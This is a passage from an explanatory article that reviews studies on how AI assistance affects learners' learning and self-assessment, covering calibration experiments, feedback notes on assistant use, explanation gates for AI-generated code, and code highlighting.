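Students may also know that AI is harming their learning and use it anyway. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study of chess clubs. Players who could ask an AI tutor for help whenever they liked improved by 30 per cent, while players who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64 per cent. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on both this study and the Turkish trial, compares the tutor to a jar of cookies in the kitchen. The players over-relied on it even though they understood that this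 would hurt their long-term progress. They apparently monitored their learning accurately but didn't act on what they knew, so correcting students' beliefs would not be enough to solve that problem.

### A prediction that fell along with the score

Bastani and colleagues found that students did not notice that AI had harmed their learning, but Ballotti's (2026) doctoral thesis on introductory statistics, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration*, found something closer to the opposite. Ballotti had expected people who practised with AI to take credit for its help. *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) gave some reason to expect this. Its eight experiments, with 2,440 people, examined how outside help makes people overconfident in what they can do themselves.

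Ballotti's participants watched a statistics lecture and then worked on practice problems. They were randomly assigned to use AI throughout the practice, only after a delay, or not at all. Before taking a test without help, they all predicted how well they would do.

People who had AI throughout predicted significantly lower scores than people who had no AI. Practising with AI harmed learning, but Ballotti did not find the expected overconfidence. Making people wait for AI did not significantly improve learning. The thesis's abstract also mentions small positive effects of AI-assisted practice on learning, which are hard to reconcile with the harm it reports.

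In Ballotti's experiment, as in the tic-tac-toe experiment, people's judgements of themselves fell along with their results. Ballotti's is more useful in one respect, because people predicted how well they would do on an upcoming test without AI. Their predictions may not have fallen by the same amount as their scores.

The wording of the questions could explain why the Turkish students missed the harm and Ballotti's participants did not. Asking people to predict their score "without external assistance" reminds them that the help will be gone, just as asking about several delays reminded people in the memory experiments that they forget. Asking students how much they have learned doesn't remind them of this. Experience could also explain the difference, since by 2026 most students had used chatbots for years and had probably heard many warnings about relying on them. The studies also differed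 in subject, age group and AI tool, so both explanations are guesses.

A 704-person experiment on fractions had a similar result to Ballotti's, with learners underestimating themselves on average. So people who learn with AI don't always become overconfident about what they can do without it.

### What the model knows and what its users think it knows

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and these often give some indication of how trustworthy its answer is. On a multiple-choice question, for example, researchers can compare the probability the model assigns to B with those for A, C and D. Users normally see only the text, which may sound equally certain however trustworthy the answer is.

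Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. They showed 301 people questions together with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which are now old. These AUCs are for the 122 people who saw the models' usual explanations:

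| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but users were only slightly better than chance at telling them apart. They did about as poorly as participants in Study 2 by Fernandes and colleagues, where the average AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it. People who rated themselves more highly on a topic were not reliably better at judging the answers.

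The users also overestimated how often the models were right. With GPT-3.5, the typical gap between their confidence and the model's accuracy was about 29 percentage points. However, the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of the chosen questions right. A person who had learned from experience that AI is usually right on ordinary questions would look very overconfident on this set, so the gap is not a general measure of overtrust.

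In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers with long explanations, short explanations or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling which answers were right. Across all three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

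Kaufman similarly found that an incomplete comment on an assertion made programmers more confident but no more accurate. In both cases, people seem to have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. A coding assistant that explains every function at length could have the same effect, although Steyvers and colleagues tested only questions with short answers.

Changing how certain the models sounded was more useful. People were rightly less confident in answers that began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, users' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their answers to the questions did not. They were better at recognising a doubtful answer, but most didn't know enough about the subject to replace it with a better one. A student who suspects that a function is wrong but can't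 write a correct one is in a similar position.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* suggests that a long, fluent explanation may also make people think they understand more themselves. This may be true, but Steyvers and colleagues asked only whether the AI's answer was correct. An experiment by Li and colleagues, described in the same paper, is better evidence that confidence in a tool can affect confidence in oneself. When an AI system displayed high confidence, people became more confident in their own decisions and stayed more confident after they stopped using it.

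### Which judgement did each study test?

The results look less contradictory when sorted by what people were judging:

| Judgement | Study | What people judged | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | Steyvers and colleagues | Whether an AI's answer was right | Overconfidence and poor discrimination |
| The answer is correct | Fernandes and colleagues | Answers they had given with ChatGPT | Overconfidence and poor discrimination, but no more than without AI |
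| I understand it | Bastani and colleagues | How much mathematics they had learned | GPT Base students did not notice that they had learned less |
| I could do it alone | Ballotti | Their score on a coming test without help | Lower predictions with AI, and no sign of overconfidence |
| I could do it alone | Fernandes and colleagues | How many questions they could solve without AI | The same average estimate before and after using ChatGPT |
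| The tool helped me | Fernandes and colleagues | Their scores with and without ChatGPT | They probably overestimated a real benefit |

The evidence is strongest on whether answers are correct, since both studies collected many ratings from each person and checked every answer. It is weakest on understanding. Bastani and colleagues tested whether students could solve similar problems, which someone can sometimes do by remembering a procedure without knowing why it works. None of these studies asked people to explain an AI's answer and then compared the explanation with how well they thought they understood it.

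## What makes these judgements more accurate?

Researchers who try to fix these problems usually want three things at once. They want people to judge themselves more accurately (better calibration), hand less of the work to the tool (less reliance) and know more afterwards (more learning). These don't have to come together. Take a student who expects to score 80 per cent on a quiz about some generated code and scores 50:

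| | Expected score | Actual score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 50% | +30 |
| After becoming more modest | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| After learning more and feeling surer | 95% | 65% | +30 |
| After learning more without feeling surer | 80% | 80% | 0 |

A warning about overconfidence might produce the second row, where the student judges their understanding perfectly but understands the code as poorly as before. Good teaching might produce the third, where the student understands more but is just as overconfident. Reliance isn't in the table because a student can stop asking for complete answers without changing any of these numbers. Most experiments on remedies measured only one or two of the three aims.

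### Telling people how they used the assistant

Maier and colleagues measured all three. In August 2026 they had 704 UK adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. Everyone saw the right answer after each practice problem. Most could also consult an AI assistant, which gave hints by default and a complete answer only on request.

The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI, one had only the assistant, and the other three had the assistant plus feedback, a reward, or both.

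For the feedback, a language model wrote a short note after each problem, based on a record of the chat. The note described how the person had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to notice about their own understanding. If the assistant had done all the working, the note could point out that "the practice on this one was reading it rather than doing it". It did not tell people to ask for less help. For the reward, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for nothing more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for a partial result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer.

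| | Problems on which people asked for the complete answer | Practice score | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of a right answer in the test by about half (1.51). Each effect was about five percentage points. Both results are a little fragile because they rely on one-sided tests, though the researchers had registered these in advance. The two-sided range for requests (0.22 to 1.00) ends at 1, which means no effect, and the range for test scores (0.98 to 2.33) includes it.

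The notes seem to have worked by making people less likely to ask for complete answers on one problem after another. About 38 per cent of people with feedback asked for at least one complete answer, almost the same share as among people with AI only. But after asking for one, people with feedback asked again on the next problem 56 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those without it.

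The reward made people consult the assistant less overall. It did not significantly reduce requests for complete answers, and it did not raise test scores. Perhaps the points gave people a reason to avoid the assistant without helping them see when a hint would be useful.

People with AI did only slightly worse on the test than people without it, and the difference could easily be chance, so there was little harm to repair. The feedback group scored about the same as those who had practised alone. This is evidence for a better way of using AI, but not for an advantage over working without it.

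### Better scores, same calibration

Just before the test, everyone predicted how many of the six questions they would get right. They also rated their confidence after each test answer. Their average predictions follow from the scores and errors that Maier and colleagues report:

| | Predicted (of 6), roughly | Actual (of 6), roughly | Bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.0 | 3.9 | −0.93 | 0.75 |
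| AI only | 3.2 | 3.7 | −0.53 | 0.70 |
| AI with feedback | 3.4 | 4.0 | −0.60 | 0.75 |
| AI with reward | 2.8 | 3.5 | −0.68 | 0.76 |
| AI with both | 3.3 | 3.8 | −0.55 | 0.72 |

Every group was underconfident on average, and neither bias nor discrimination differed significantly between the groups. Compared with the AI-only group, people who received feedback scored about 0.3 questions higher and predicted scores about 0.2 higher, so the gap between predicted and actual scores was almost the same.

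The content of the notes helps to explain this. The researchers had told the model not to say whether anything was right or wrong, or mention a later test, so people learned how they had been working but not how well. Someone can act on "I keep asking for the answer" without changing their mind about how good they are at fractions. The right answers were more useful for predicting a score, and every group had already seen them.

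The experiment could also have missed a modest improvement. Six questions are very few for measuring discrimination, and the researchers had to exclude 303 of the 704 participants from that analysis because those participants got every question right or every question wrong. A rough calculation from the reported spread suggests that feedback could have shifted the average prediction by about 0.4 of a question, relative to the score, without the experiment detecting it.

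Lowering these people's confidence would have made their judgements less accurate. People who warn about false confidence assume that others are overconfident. An instructor who hasn't compared students' predictions with their scores doesn't know whether to lower their confidence or raise it.

### Closing the window and trying it

In Maier and colleagues' study, practice scores were a better guide to test scores when people practised without AI. Those people got 68 per cent right in practice and 65 per cent in the test. People with only AI got 77 per cent right in practice and 62 per cent in the test, so anyone relying on their practice scores would have overestimated their test scores by 15 points.

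On average, the people with AI didn't take their less reliable scores at face value. The people without AI had more reliable scores but didn't use them well, since they predicted only about 50 per cent. Having a reliable score doesn't guarantee an accurate judgement, but learners who have only ever worked with help don't have such a score to judge from.

Students can judge their understanding more accurately if they first test themselves without help. In Koriat and Bjork's experiments, students could have recreated the test conditions by covering "kittens" and trying to recall it from "cats". With generated code, a student can close the editor and the chat, read only the exercise, and try to write the key part. For the temperature loop, the student would have to decide where the loop stops, and would find out before the quiz whether they could come up with the `- 1`.

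Self-testing also helps people learn. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people perform better later when they produce an answer than when they read one. A self-test can therefore serve two of the three aims, which few of the other remedies are meant to do.

The timing of a judgement also affects its accuracy. In 1991, Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky compared judgements of learning that people made straight after studying a pair of words with those made some minutes later. The later judgements were far better at separating the words people would recall from those they would forget. Psychologists call this the delayed-judgement effect. A common explanation is that the answer is still in mind just after study, so nearly everything feels easy to recall. After a delay, people have to fetch it from longer-term memory, as they will in the test.

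In a follow-up, Dunlosky and Nelson found that waiting helped little unless people saw only the first word of the pair when they made the judgement. So a student who rereads the loop the next day may judge their understanding no more accurately than before. They need to return to the exercise with the loop hidden.

The improvement may come partly from the practice people get at recalling the word when they make the judgement. That would be a problem for a researcher measuring self-knowledge, but would matter little to a student who wants to pass. It is less certain whether the effect carries over from word pairs to code. A student might remember a loop perfectly and still be unable to adapt it, so a good self-test should also include a small change, such as counting the days that were colder than the day before.

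### Explaining the code before using it

Another approach requires people to show that they understand generated code before they can use it. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this with 78 novices, mostly undergraduates and some recent coding bootcamp graduates, in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. "Epistemic debt" means code that someone has but does not understand.

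The participants had up to 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing courses. One group wrote it by hand. Another had unrestricted use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside a code editor. The last group had the same AI model, but whenever they tried to add its code, a window opened where they had to explain the code's logic and how it handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the page keeps track of. A second AI model marked the explanation from 1 to 5. Participants could not add the code until they scored at least 3, which required explaining why the code worked as well as what it did.

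Then Sankaranarayanan switched off the AI and planted a bug. The page no longer waited for the database to confirm a course before showing it, so a course could appear and then vanish when the user reloaded the page. Everyone had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the page | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Average time building it | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
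| Fixed the bug afterwards | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The difference between six and 16 is large, and the two AI groups had built pages of about the same quality. But the window had more or less prepared people for the bug, which was a faulty state update, because its questions always covered state updates. One of the sample explanations used to set the marking standard was about the keyword that the bug removed. Of the people in the explanation group who fixed the bug, 64 per cent said the window was the only reason they knew where to look. A bug in the search box, for example, might have produced a much smaller difference.

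The experiment also can't separate the effect of explaining code from the effect of slowing down, as Sankaranarayanan acknowledges. A third group of AI users who had to wait a few minutes before adding code, without explaining it, would have helped. The comparison with people who worked by hand is even rougher, because they had completed only 42 per cent of the requirements when their time ran out.

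Sankaranarayanan calculates each group's epistemic debt by subtracting its repair rate from its score for the page. For unrestricted AI, that is 92.4 minus 23.1, or 69.3 points. The experiment measured learning, and this figure isn't a bias score, because none of the participants predicted whether they could fix a bug. Those who failed may have known that they didn't understand their code.

Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked students to judge their own ability in the second of two studies in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*. The 42 students, who were on data-structures courses, worked with AI in three ways. In one, they got the code and an explanation straight away. In "Lead-and-Reveal", they had to describe what the next step should do before each line appeared. In "Trace-and-Predict", they had to work out the values of variables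 as the code ran and explain parts of it. After each, they rated how confident they were that they could write, modify or extend similar code without AI. Later they filled in missing lines of similar programs on their own.

| | Code straight away | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8 minutes | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Later score without AI | 58% | 55% | 64% |
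| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The scores did not differ significantly, so the extra work brought no clear gain in learning. (In the first study, with 82 students, an earlier version of Lead-and-Reveal had produced the highest average score of eight methods, though not significantly. In the second, it produced the lowest of three.)

Kazemitabaar and colleagues conclude that Lead-and-Reveal brought students' perceived ability closer to their actual ability, because it was the only technique for which the two were significantly correlated. That doesn't show that it worked better than the other two techniques, since a difference between correlations of 0.26 and 0.16 could easily arise by chance in a study of this size. The reported p-values fit 84 observations, which suggests the analysis counted each student twice, once for each test problem. If each student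 were counted once, a correlation of 0.26 would not be significant. Even a strong correlation would not rule out overconfidence.

These two papers reach different conclusions about learning, perhaps because they tested different things. Sankaranarayanan's participants repaired the same program they had explained, while the students in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study had to apply what they had learned to new problems. Explaining a program may help people remember that program without helping them much with the next one. Going back over code after adding it was associated with better comprehension among Copilot users, but it is also untested as a remedy.

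### Knowing what a good answer looks like

*Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* reports a much larger change in the relationship between confidence and skill. Twenty-two students who had recently finished a first programming course spent 30 to 40 minutes learning to write requests that would make an AI tool teach them. They learned, for example, to say what they were stuck on, give their level, and ask for something like a worked example instead of a solution.

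| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in using AI to learn (of 5) | 3.72 | 4.63 |
| Correlation between confidence and score | −0.15 | 0.54 |

A plausible reason for the change is that the training taught students how a request would be marked. Kruger and Dunning thought people need this kind of knowledge to judge themselves. Before the training, none of the students told the AI what role to play, and they could hardly have marked themselves down for leaving this out when they didn't know it counted.

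The study had so few students that the later correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and it had no comparison group. Average confidence also ended close to the top of the scale, so the students could have become both better at ranking themselves and more overconfident.

More importantly, the score measured how well students wrote requests to AI. The study did not test whether they could code, or whether they learned more programming when they used the requests they had practised. Students earned some of the marks for including phrases such as "act as a tutor", which one student found redundant. The result is encouraging about students' ability to judge how well they use AI, but it isn't evidence that they know how well they understand code, such as a loop.

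### Marking the doubtful parts

Other remedies try to help people judge the code itself. *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers four runs of a Python course in Japan, where students suggested, among other things, that the AI "flag the parts that might be wrong". These students mostly asked the AI to interpret errors, correct code or check it, and only rarely to explain it, so they were leaving the checking to the AI as well as the writing.

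Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two ways of highlighting generated code with 30 employees of a large technology company. Each person had ten minutes to correct faulty Python code for each of three small problems. The code came from Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, so the study tests the idea more than any current tool. One version highlighted the words and symbols that the model had given a low probability. Another highlighted those that people were likely to change.

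| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Highlighting improbable code had no benefit. Highlighting likely changes made people significantly faster than highlighting improbable code did, but it is less certain that they were faster than people with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

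The probabilities were a fairly good guide to short answers in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, but they failed for code, which can be correct in many ways. In the temperature loop, a model could call the counter `rises`, `count` or `warmer`, so each name gets a modest probability even though all of them are correct. The model could also give a high probability to a mistaken `- 2`. A programmer following the highlights would then check the name and miss the bug.

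The researchers made the more successful highlights by having six other people correct the same code and marking whatever at least four of them had changed. This was close to giving participants an answer key. An ordinary tool wouldn't have that advantage, because it would have to predict changes to code that nobody has corrected yet.

Even good highlights can encourage a new kind of reliance, since people may take a mark on one symbol as a sign that the rest is fine. In one program, only a single zero was highlighted. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests provided, but left a fault that they didn't cover. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted the faulty version, about the same share as without highlights, but they did so a little sooner. These numbers are tiny, and Vasconcelos and colleagues leave the question of whether highlights encourage this reliance for later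 work.

The study measured speed and editing. It did not measure calibration, because participants did not rate how likely their code was to be right. Highlighting might improve calibration about code, as matching the wording to the model's confidence did for short answers, but it would not show students whether they understood the code.

### The price of a forced step

Forced steps take time, and people try to avoid them. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the explanations added about 16 minutes to a 48-minute task, though people still finished well before those who wrote the page by hand. At first, 72 per cent of the group described the explanation window as annoying or an obstacle. Participants needed 2.4 attempts on average to get past it, and 62 per cent of the rejected explanations only repeated the request or the names in the code. When people tried to avoid the window by editing the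 file directly, the software undid their changes. One participant who gave empty explanations could not fix the bug.

Those people were in a paid session on a monitored system. At home, a student could paste the question into another chatbot and submit its explanation, which might well pass. Maier and colleagues cite work showing that users may get round restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available, and that withholding answers can demotivate weaker students. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, 15 of the 42 students did not want to use Trace-and-Predict, which took 2.66 times as long as getting the code straight away. Lead-and-Reveal took 1.82 times as long. Given the extra time, an instructor would want clearer evidence of learning than either method has produced.

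Notes like Maier and colleagues' take seconds to read and don't block anything, so nobody needs to get round them, though people can stop reading them. A five-point gain is quite good for so little effort if it lasts. The test followed immediately, so the gain may turn out to be temporary.

A self-test needs no special software and takes only a few minutes, though it can be uncomfortable. But students have to choose to do it, and those who feel sure they understand the code have the least reason to test themselves. An instructor could instead build the test into the assignment. A few days after handing in a program, students would predict their score on three short questions about it, then answer them in class without AI. Students would find out what they can do alone, and the instructor would have each student's predicted and actual scores, which few of the programming studies collected.
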